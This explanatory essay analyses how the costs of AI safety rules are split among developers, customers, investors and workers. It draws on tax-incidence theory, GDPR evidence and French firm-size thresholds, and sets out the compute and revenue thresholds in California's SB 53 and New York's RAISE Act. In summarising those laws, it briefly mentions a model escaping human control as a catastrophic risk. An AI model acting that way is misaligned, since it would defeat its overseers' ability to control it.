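# Who Bears the Costs of AI Safety Regulation Under Different Policy Instruments

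## How the cost of a rule moves from the firm that must comply to others

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official rules governments use to try to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, whether caused by accidents, criminal misuse, or models that act against their makers' intentions. Legislators have several instruments. A compute threshold applies a rule to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing. An evaluation mandate requires companies to test or audit their models, sometimes through an outside body. Licensing requires developers to get official approval before they train or release a model. Liability makes companies pay for harm after it occurs, and a usage tax charges them for each unit of AI service they sell. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills of all kinds in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026,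 *Mapping AI Policy*).

All of these instruments cost money, and the company that must comply often doesn't bear the whole cost. It can raise its prices, pay its staff or suppliers less, return less to its investors, or give up the product and leave its customers to find another. Economists use the word incidence for how the cost is distributed after prices and behaviour have adjusted. They developed the theory for taxes, mostly in the nineteenth century, and much of it also applies to regulation.

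### Who must pay and who ends up poorer

The people who finally bear a cost (its economic burden) may not be those to whom the law assigns it (its statutory burden). Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, illustrate this with the US payroll tax. Employers and employees each legally owe half, but on the standard view employees bear the whole tax because employers lower wages to make up for their half.

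RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a study for the British competition authority of the time, uses the example of a product that sells for £10 and a new cost of £1 on every unit. Buyers bear the whole cost if the price rises to £11, and sellers bear it all if the price stays at £10. Pass-through is the change in price for a one-unit rise in the seller's cost per unit, so if the price rises to £10.60, pass-through is 60%.

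In the basic theory, how buyers and sellers split the cost does not depend on which side hands over the money. If the government collected the £1 from buyers at the till, sellers would have to drop their posted price to £9.60 to keep their customers, and buyers would again pay £10.60 in total.

What fixes the figure at 60% rather than 10% or 100%? In a competitive market, where no single seller can influence the price, the answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in output when sellers receive 1% more. Write them as e_D and e_S, both as positive numbers, and write ρ for pass-through. A small tax raises the buyers' price in proportion to ρ, so purchases fall in proportion to e_D × ρ. Sellers' receipts fall by the remainder, 1 − ρ, so output falls in proportion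 to e_S × (1 − ρ). Purchases and output must stay equal, which gives

ρ = e_S / (e_S + e_D).

The cost of a rule falls more heavily on whichever side of the market, buyers or sellers, is less able to change how much it buys or sells when the price changes. With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear 75% of the cost; if the elasticities were reversed, they would bear 25%. If firms can expand at a constant cost per unit, supply is perfectly elastic and buyers bear the whole cost. An AI company that can always rent more chips at the going rate is close to this case, while one whose data centres are full would bear some of the cost itself.

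All this assumes that every seller faces the new cost. RBB Economics points out that when only one of many competing sellers faces it, that seller cannot pass any of it on, because buyers would go to its rivals.

### When a few firms set the price

The market for the most capable AI models has only a handful of sellers, so the competitive formula is only a starting point. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, extend it to monopoly and to markets between monopoly and perfect competition. Under monopoly, pass-through depends on the elasticities and also on the curvature of demand, meaning whether the remaining customers become more or less sensitive to price as the price rises.

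Suppose a monopolist can make each unit for $20 and sells 100 units minus one for every dollar of its price. Its most profitable price is $60, at which it sells 40 units. A tax of $10 per unit raises that price to $65, an increase of half the tax. A monopolist always passes on half of a per-unit tax when its demand curve is a straight line and its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) is constant.

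If demand instead has a constant elasticity e, pass-through is e/(e − 1), which is more than one. With an elasticity of 2, the monopolist maximizes profit by charging twice its unit cost, so each extra dollar of cost adds two dollars to the price. Demand for AI services is unlikely to follow either textbook curve exactly, but the gap between pass-through rates of one half and two is a fair measure of how much the unknown shape matters.

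A monopolist that passes on 50% of a tax still bears more than the other 50%. In the straight-line example, the government collects $350 (35 units at $10), while the monopolist's profit falls by $375 and its customers lose $187.50 in higher prices and forgone purchases. Together, these losses exceed the revenue because the monopolist was already selling too little, and the tax makes it sell less. Weyl and Fabinger show that for a very small tax, the monopolist loses the full amount of the tax and buyers lose a further fraction ρ of it, where ρ is the pass-through rate, so the two shares add up to more than one.

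The table below shows the losses for each dollar that a very small tax raises under different market structures, assuming the same demand curve and constant unit cost. The middle row uses the standard Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' output as given.

| Market | Buyers lose | Sellers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Four equal rivals | $0.80 | $0.40 |
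| Monopoly | $0.50 | $1.00 |

More competition raises pass-through here, which is the usual expectation, but this does not hold in every market. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2023) shows that if each firm's marginal cost rises even modestly with output, stronger competition lowers pass-through in the normal case where it is below 100%. Whether AI firms' marginal costs rise with output depends on how short of computing capacity they are, which changes from year to year. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2021) corrected Weyl and Fabinger's analysis of price discrimination and of outside supply entering a market, but not their tax formulas.

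Recent US tariffs show how unevenly a cost can be split. The average tariff rose from 2.6% to 13% over 2025. In a February 2026 post on the blog Liberty Street Economics, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American firms and consumers bore nearly 90% of the burden. According to a summary of their figures by the think tank ITIF (2026), a 10% tariff in the first eight months of the year raised import prices by 9.4% and lowered foreign exporters' prices by only 0.6%. Prices also adjusted slowly. In the New York Fed's regional surveys of July 2026, nearly half of the firms that had paid tariffs still planned further price increases to recover the cost. A measurement taken soon after a rule comes into force may therefore overstate the firms' share of the cost and understate their customers' share.

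Evidence from the past couple of decades has also often contradicted the basic theory, and *Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti 2024) reviews examples. Firms pass most of an increase in value-added tax, a sales tax common in Europe, on to consumers but keep most of the benefit of a cut, and some evidence shows this difference lasting a decade. When France cut the rate on sit-down restaurants by nine percentage points, consumers got about 13% of the benefit and restaurant owners about 55%; the rest went to workers and suppliers. Recent research on payroll taxes also contradicts the standard view, finding that firms may bear most of the employer's portion. Contrary to the theory, who legally pays a tax can also affect who bears it, for instance where evasion is common or buyers fail to notice the tax. For AI rules, the formulas are best read as a guide to the direction of effects rather than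 their size. The asymmetry between tax increases and cuts also suggests that repealing a costly rule might not bring prices back down, though nobody has tested this on AI.

### Four kinds of cost

Taxes are the easy case because they usually rise with sales. AI safety rules impose costs of four kinds, and each travels differently.

A per-unit cost, such as a charge on every AI query, grows with sales. A legal obligation can work the same way without being called a tax. *Appendix 7.2* of a British competition inquiry into household energy counted the cost of meeting environmental and social obligations among suppliers' marginal costs. The pass-through formulas apply directly to costs like these. The main difference from a tax is that the money goes to auditors, lawyers and engineers instead of the government.

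Fixed compliance costs, such as the cost of writing a safety framework, are about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Delay costs arise when a finished model has to wait for release. If a model would earn $100 million a month, a three-month review costs the company $300 million in sales, although some of those sales may only be postponed. Meanwhile, users go without the model, and a rival already on the market may pick up the business. A young company that spends $2 million a month and has $18 million in the bank would use up a third of its cash during the same review. Estimates built from compliance invoices leave out these delay costs.

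Risk-bearing costs come from payments that may never fall due, such as fines or damages after an accident. A 1% yearly chance of a $500 million judgment costs $5 million a year on average, and a cautious firm or its insurer will count it as more because a single bad year could be ruinous. If the danger grows with use, the firm has reason to include this cost in its price, like any other per-unit cost. A "judgment-proof" firm, one with too few assets to pay the judgment, can ignore part of this cost.

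Many AI safety duties impose fixed costs. A fixed cost reduces a firm's profit by the same amount whatever price it charges, so the most profitable price stays the same and the firm has no reason to change it. Compass Lexecon (2022) reports that competition authorities generally presume in merger and cartel cases that firms do not pass fixed costs on, but argues that the answer should depend on the industry and the firm. RBB Economics also accepts that firms sometimes pass them on. The cost of a duty to test each new model does not rise with sales, but it does rise with the number of models, so a developer may respond by releasing fewer of them.

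The firm's owners pay at first, and the burden depends on the firm's size. A requirement that costs $5 million a year equals 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in sales, but 10% for a firm with $50 million. If both earned a margin of 8% before the rule, the large firm's profit falls from $800 million to $795 million, while the small firm's $4 million profit becomes a $1 million loss. *Champagne Regulations on a Beer Budget*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes this a main objection to regulation in general, and economists have measured the effect in other industries.

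A fixed compliance cost raises prices once it forces the small firm to close. In the earlier example with a straight-line demand curve, four rivals with a unit cost of $20 each would charge $36 and earn $256 each before overheads. One firm has overheads of $200, the others have none, and a new rule costs every firm $100. The price does not change at first, because the fixed cost does not enter the firms' pricing decisions. But the firm with overheads now loses $44 and closes. With three firms left, the price rises to $40 and each earns $400, or $300 after paying for the rule, compared with $256 before it. Customers therefore pay more because of the rule, and the surviving firms gain from it.

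Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, found something similar in American cement. He estimated a model of firms' entry and investment decisions before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments significantly raised the cost of setting up a new plant, which owners cannot recover if they leave the market, and he estimated that producers and consumers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An ordinary compliance estimate, which adds up what firms spend, misses the harm to consumers and shows a loss for firms already in the market, when they actually gained. Ryan's figures depend on his model of how the firms compete, and cement is very different from AI. But both industries have few sellers and a very high cost of entry, the features that drive his result.

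### The AI supply chain

A cost can also move between industries. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI business into seven stages, from chip makers to end users. At the top, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use. Most developers rent computing from the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Data suppliers come next, followed by model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

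Downstream developers modify AI models or build products on them, such as a hiring tool or a coding assistant. Other platforms help distribute or support the products, and end users are the people or businesses that use them. One company can occupy several stages, as Google does by renting out computing, training models and selling applications.

When a rule imposes a cost at one stage of the supply chain, the share that reaches the end user is the product of the pass-through rates at that stage and each later one. If a model developer passes on 80% of a per-unit cost and the application builder passes on half of what reaches it, the end user pays 40 cents of each dollar. According to RBB Economics, a company that both develops the model and builds the application usually transfers the model to its own product team at cost, so the first rate is effectively 100% and the end user pays 50 cents.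 Policies can also change how profits are split between the stages. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds, in a formal model, that policies that push application builders to compete harder on quality tend to lower the builders' profits and raise those of the company that supplies them with the AI model.

A firm can also pass costs back to those who supply its labour, capital and other inputs. *Tax incidence* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) lists workers, who may receive lower wages, and owners of capital, who may receive lower returns, alongside consumers. A model developer is unlikely to get lower prices from a chip designer as dominant as Nvidia, but the developer's own investors are more exposed. They cannot withdraw money already spent on training a model, so in the short run they bear whatever costs the developer fails to pass on. New investors can put their money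 elsewhere, so in the long run they will fund the industry only if prices are high enough to give them a normal return.

### Training compute

Many AI safety rules decide who is covered by counting computation. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, while it works through a huge body of text or other data. The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It measures a total amount of work. (Chip makers quote operations per second, a speed, with a confusingly similar abbreviation.)

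A common approximation is that training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days, if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice.

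Regulators like a threshold based on computation because it is easy to check. Curl and Rozenshtein note that cloud companies already meter computing to bill for it. The threshold also spares most small firms, since few can pay for 29,000 chips. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, and a fixed threshold will miss models that regulators meant to catch.

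A threshold also affects incidence by splitting the market. Only developers above it bear the cost, and the rule may not reach foreign firms or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If customers regard the uncovered models as good substitutes, the covered developers cannot raise prices much and their owners bear more of the cost. Some customers will still switch, which is a form of what economists call leakage, the movement of activity to places, firms or models that a rule does not reach. RBB Economics found some empirical support for the idea that firms pass on less of a cost when their rivals escape it, but no clear evidence of how much less.

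### Who pays when there is no rule

AI accidents cost money whether or not a government regulates. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital, its patients and its insurer pay. Ordinary tort law, under which injured people can sue for damages, already shifts some of these costs to AI companies or threatens to. Curl and Rozenshtein cite suits against Character.AI and OpenAI by parents whose children died by suicide. But they also point out that lawsuits tend to undercompensate people who cannot afford a lawyer, and large groups whose individual losses are too small to litigate. These victims bear whatever losses they do not recover, and the product sells for less than its full cost to society.

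The incidence of a rule is the difference between how costs are distributed with the rule and how they would be distributed without it. Suppose accidents cost bystanders $30 million a year, and a testing duty that costs $10 million would prevent $18 million of that. Counting only compliance spending would capture the $10 million loss to AI firms and their customers but miss the $18 million gain to bystanders. If the tests prevented only $4 million of harm, the rule would cost more than it saved, but bystanders would still gain from it.

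The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that richer people value safety more and so get more of the benefit, while poorer people pay for it through higher prices and lower wages. This argument is about regulation in general, and how well it applies to AI would depend on whom AI accidents harm. The baseline risk is hard to measure, especially for catastrophes. Curl and Rozenshtein identify actuarial uncertainty as the key limitation of requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes.

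The baseline should also include what companies already do voluntarily. Suppose a new law requires tests that cost $5 million a year. A developer that already spends $4 million a year on those tests has to spend only $1 million more, while a competitor that has done no testing has to spend the full $5 million.

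## What privacy law and size thresholds did to small and large firms

Most AI safety laws are too new for anyone to have measured who pays for them. Economists have had more time to study both the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and rules that apply once a firm reaches a certain size.

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms in the EU and to firms elsewhere that serve people there. Firms must keep records of how they use personal data, protect the data, report breaches, and answer requests from people who want to see or delete their data. Many must also appoint a data protection officer. The officer's salary is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of answering requests grows with the number of customers. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

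### Apps that left and apps that never launched

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until autumn 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of that year the store offered almost a million fewer apps than a year earlier, a fall of 32%. Most of the departing apps had few users, and together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage.

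The fall in new apps probably mattered more to users. After the GDPR took effect, launches fell by 47.2% and usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45.3%. These similar declines suggest that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. If they could, higher costs would have put off mainly the weak apps, and usage would have fallen much less. Using a model of how readily people switch between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they had been getting from the store. Most of the apps are free, so this loss would come from a poorer choice of apps rather than higher prices.

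These estimates assume that the GDPR caused the change, and the study has no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues see this as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but another cause could have produced much the same figures.

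Critics of the study think Google itself removed many of the apps. It announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017 and was clearing out old and low-quality ones. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's App Store had no comparable drop. In the study's favor, apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location, were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that did not (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also acting against apps that broke its own privacy rules, so this difference could reflect Google's enforcement rather than the GDPR.

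Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in launches, because launches also roughly halved on Apple's store. A maturing market could still explain part of the fall. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. This suggests the GDPR did reduce the number of apps, though perhaps by less than the third that disappeared. The survey could not reach developers who had already quit.

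### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

Websites could reduce their legal risk by sharing data with fewer outside vendors, which most sites use to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its number of vendors by about 15%, from 14.5. Three quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline.

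The cuts fell mainly on smaller vendors. The market's Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares (a monopoly scores 10,000), rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Google's share of all the links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, even though the proportion of sites using its main advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%. Sites that had used both that platform and a competing one, and then dropped one of them, kept Google's in 98.9% of cases.

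Economists had predicted that privacy laws would help large companies because users would be more willing to consent to companies they knew. Johnson and colleagues found little sign that consent was the reason large vendors gained share, since concentration rose about as much on sites without consent tools as on sites with them. The sites seem to have preferred big vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered a better product or looked legally safer. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* and also found fewer vendor connections and a more concentrated market.

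Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the average number of vendors and overall concentration were back to where they started. Advertising was the main exception, with 6.3% fewer vendors per site and a market 6.3% more concentrated than before. The recovery was less complete than it looks, because vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year and would probably have kept growing without the law. Enforcement was also weak, and regulators fined nobody over these practices until December 2020, so we can infer little from the rebound about how sites would respond to strict enforcement.

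Sites with only a small European audience made some of the largest cuts, dropping about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. At 4% of that revenue, the fine for a large company that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe could equal 80% of its European revenue for the year, compared with 4% for one that earns all its revenue there. This gives foreign firms a strong reason to comply or leave the European market.

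### Investors moved away from young European firms

Start-ups seeking investment may have borne part of the cost. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. After enforcement began in May 2018, EU ventures received less money in fewer deals than would be expected from the comparison groups. The drop was largest for firms that were new, worked with data, or sold to consumers. The law's passage in 2016 had much less effect than its enforcement.

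MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that an early version of the study found a 17.6% fall in the number of EU deals and a 39.6% fall in the amount per deal, relative to the United States. These figures may overstate Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, European funding falls by $10 million and the American benchmark rises by the same amount, so the gap widens by $20 million.

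*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, provides some evidence of such a shift. It found that US investors made fewer deals in the EU after the rollout and turned to ventures closer to home. They also invested more often in groups led by European firms, which partly offset the decline. The data in both studies end in 2019 (the economists' summary for Competition Policy International confirms this for the original study), so they cannot show whether the effect lasted.

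### A cost that grew in the second year

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group than the app study. It uses records for about 37,000 firms from a large cloud-computing provider (one of the economists works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services). It compares firms that used only European data centres with firms that used only American ones, matching them by industry and earlier usage. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the GDPR. In the first year after it took effect, firms using European data centres stored 12.9% less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend, and their use of computing was 7.8% lower. In the second year, the gaps were 25.7% for storage and 15.4% for computing.

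A fall in data use does not directly show what the law cost. To estimate that, Demirer and colleagues looked at how firms combined computing, C, with data, D. If the GDPR adds a fraction λ to the price of data, a firm that minimizes its costs chooses a ratio

C/D ∝ [(1 + λ) × p_D/p_C]^σ,

where p_D and p_C are the prices of data storage and computing, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. From firms' responses to changes in cloud prices, they estimated σ at between 0.32 and 0.44, which means that firms need the two together and can't easily substitute. With σ at 0.4, suppose a firm's ratio of computing to data rises by 8% more than prices and American trends can explain. That firm is behaving as if data had become about 22% more expensive. The average estimate across the European firms was 22.4%.

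The increase in their total costs was far smaller, because data makes up only a small part of what most firms spend.

| Industry | Rise in cost of data | Rise in cost of data and computing combined | Rise in all variable costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

The increases across these industries total roughly €18.1 billion a year, excluding fixed compliance costs, multinational companies, and the benefits of privacy.

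The cost of data rose by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and by about 14% for the largest fifth. Small firms can therefore be at a disadvantage even in costs that grow with use, and fixed costs would add to that disadvantage. The study did not measure whether the firms raised their own prices, and an increase of less than 1% in a firm's costs would be hard to detect in its prices. The cloud provider did not start charging European customers more than American ones.

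### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Legislators often exempt small firms to protect them from costs like these, but the exemption gives a firm near the limit a reason not to grow. In France, many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council to represent staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated the cost of these laws using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

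Without such a limit, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, with many firms at 10 employees, fewer at 50, and fewer still at 500. France has more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer just above. The gap can be used to estimate the cost of the rules. Suppose a firm would make a profit of €400,000 a year with 49 employees and, before the cost of the rules, €420,000 with 58, its best size without them. It will grow if the rules cost it less than €20,000 a year and stay at 49 if they cost more. If firms with slightly less to gain from growing stay small and firms with slightly more to gain grow, the rules must cost about €20,000 a year.

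The sizes of firms away from the threshold help show whether the rules impose a cost per worker or a single fixed cost. A cost per worker makes every firm above the limit somewhat smaller, including firms with thousands of employees, while a fixed cost produces a cluster at 49 but leaves the size of much larger firms unchanged. Garicano and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the French data and found that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

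In a 2013 version of the study, Garicano and colleagues also estimated who bears the cost, and found that workers lose the most, large firms lose somewhat less, and small firms gain. Large firms hire fewer people, which pushes wages down, and small firms can then hire at the lower wage without having to follow the rules. The total loss was below 1% of GDP if wages could fall freely and above 5% if they could not, because workers then lose their jobs instead.

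This range shows how much the estimate depends on the model. Clustering can also overstate how much growth firms give up if some avoid the rules by under-reporting their staff or splitting into two companies.

### The heaviest load is in the middle

American data on compliance work contradict the claim that regulation weighs most on small firms, at least as a general rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes this argument, which is common in debates about AI laws. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) combined records of the jobs at individual workplaces with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to complying with government rules. They estimated that this share averaged between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014, with a national total of $239 billion in 2014.

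The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance first rises with firm size and then falls. In the published version, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share is 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, the share at these mid-sized firms is 18% higher than at large firms. These figures imply that large firms spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest firms do.

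Trebbi and colleagues point to fixed costs, rules that vary with firm size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs can explain why the share falls between medium and large firms. Exemptions and lighter enforcement can explain why the smallest firms spend so little.

The measure probably understates the costs to small firms. It leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, and a firm with ten employees is likely to depend on them more than one with its own legal department. The economists' brief for the Cato Institute cites industry surveys in which outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but these are averages for whole industries. The measure also omits firms that never opened because of the rules.

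These results are compatible with the findings on the GDPR. The GDPR has no minimum firm size, as Jiménez Hernández notes in a presentation of the cloud-computing study, and the smallest firms had the largest increase in the cost of data. When a law exempts small firms, more of the burden falls on those just big enough to be covered.

### How far the results apply to AI

The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms. A quarter of the fines in a public database that Demirer and colleagues examined were below €2,000, and the firms fined included restaurants. AI laws that apply only above a compute or revenue threshold, such as those in California and New York, cover only a few developers. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model would usually have no duties under such a law, so the figures on lost apps don't predict its effects well. They are more relevant to rules that apply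 directly to makers of AI applications, many of whom are small firms.

The evidence from websites applies to AI where customers share the legal risk. A hospital that could be fined for using a poorly documented model has a reason to buy from a well-known developer with a large legal department, just as websites had a reason to keep Google. If the law puts duties only on the model developer, customers have much less reason to do this and may prefer a cheaper model from a developer below the size threshold.

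The French experience suggests that developers will try to stay below a compute threshold when crossing it is expensive. This should be easier than limiting headcount, because developers plan the size of a training run in advance. It would also be harder to detect. Garicano and colleagues could see the cluster of firms with 49 employees because France has many firms, but only a handful of developers would be near a compute threshold, too few to tell deliberate avoidance from coincidence.

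Fixed duties will probably burden the smallest developers above the threshold the most. That would match the American pattern, in which mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. The French finding that workers bear most of the cost may apply less well to AI, because a leading researcher whose employer tries to cut pay can move to a competitor, possibly one that the law doesn't cover.

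## California and New York: duties that start at a compute and revenue line

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT.

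Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

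### Two levels of duty

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define two categories of developer in nearly identical words. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

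Every frontier developer has a few basic duties, whatever its revenue. It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model that lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, it also must not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

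The expensive duties apply only to large frontier developers. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, and protect its parameters from theft. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments. They must also normally send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. The framework has to cover the use of outside evaluators, but neither law expressly requires a developer to hire one.

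| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine on a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Who funds the regulator | The state | Large developers, in pro rata shares |

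These fines do not apply to smaller frontier developers. One that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the main penalty clause of either act. It does face some legal risk in California, where a worker who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees from any frontier developer (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Even for large developers the fines are modest. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line and 0.01% for one with $10 billion in revenue. The maximum fine under Europe's privacy law is at least 4% of revenue.

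### Who falls under the laws, and what they pay

California has no register of frontier developers. In New York, a new regulatory office in the Department of Financial Services will publish the names of large developers that file disclosure statements. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the companies that meet a similar test proposed by Anthropic. These five are probably also the core of the group covered by the state laws. Amazon and Microsoft each have far more than $500 million in revenue, so one training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough to make either a large frontier developer.

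Companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are outside both laws, as DWT points out.

Neither statute includes an estimate of what developers will spend. As a rough illustration, a large developer that needed ten full-time staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, would spend $4 million. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.04% for one with $10 billion. The added cost is probably lower for the leading companies because, as legislators in both states found, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer that publishes a detailed "system card" with each model can also use that card as its transparency report.

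Almost all of this cost is fixed, so the developers' owners probably bear most of it. The same is true of New York's charge for running the regulator, but the act does not specify how to calculate the "pro rata" shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the line. If they split it by revenue, that company would pay almost nothing and the largest would pay most of it. In either case, a developer's share falls when others join, so those already paying gain if the law covers more companies.

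For a developer that already complies with SB 53, the RAISE Act mainly adds this charge, faster incident reports and the disclosure statement. In that statement, a privately held company must name every owner with a stake of 5% or more. Both states can let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own, which would remove some duplication.

### What a compute line costs to cross

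We can convert a compute threshold into dollars. Suppose a chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

which is about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much, about $139 million.

These costs will fall as chips improve, while the statute's compute threshold stays the same. The table assumes that the price of computing halves every two years. Chip shortages could interrupt the decline, so the dates are only illustrative.

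| Year | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $14 million | $139 million |
| 2028 | $7 million | $69 million |
| 2030 | $3.5 million | $35 million |
| 2032 | $1.7 million | $17 million |
| 2034 | $0.9 million | $9 million |

On these assumptions, crossing California's line in 2033 will cost about as much as reaching 10^25 FLOP does today. The figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so building a model costs more. But the number of companies that can afford to cross a fixed line will keep growing.

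A company-size test prevents most of this expansion. In 2030 a start-up with $40 million in revenue might spend $35 million of its investors' money on a training run of 10^26 FLOP. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or have to help fund New York's regulator. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $300 million to $3 billion does not face the heavier duties until the next January.

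New York first tried a different way to protect small firms. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill applied only to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million in computing. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, but at $1 an hour it buys 1.4 × 10^26. As prices fell, the dollar threshold would have exempted larger and larger training runs, even those of the biggest companies, whereas a revenue test protects only small firms.

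Legislators could also raise the compute line. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them. Only the legislature can adopt those changes. New York's regulator has broader power to make rules, and from 2028 its annual report will also recommend changes to the act.

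### The fight over 10^25

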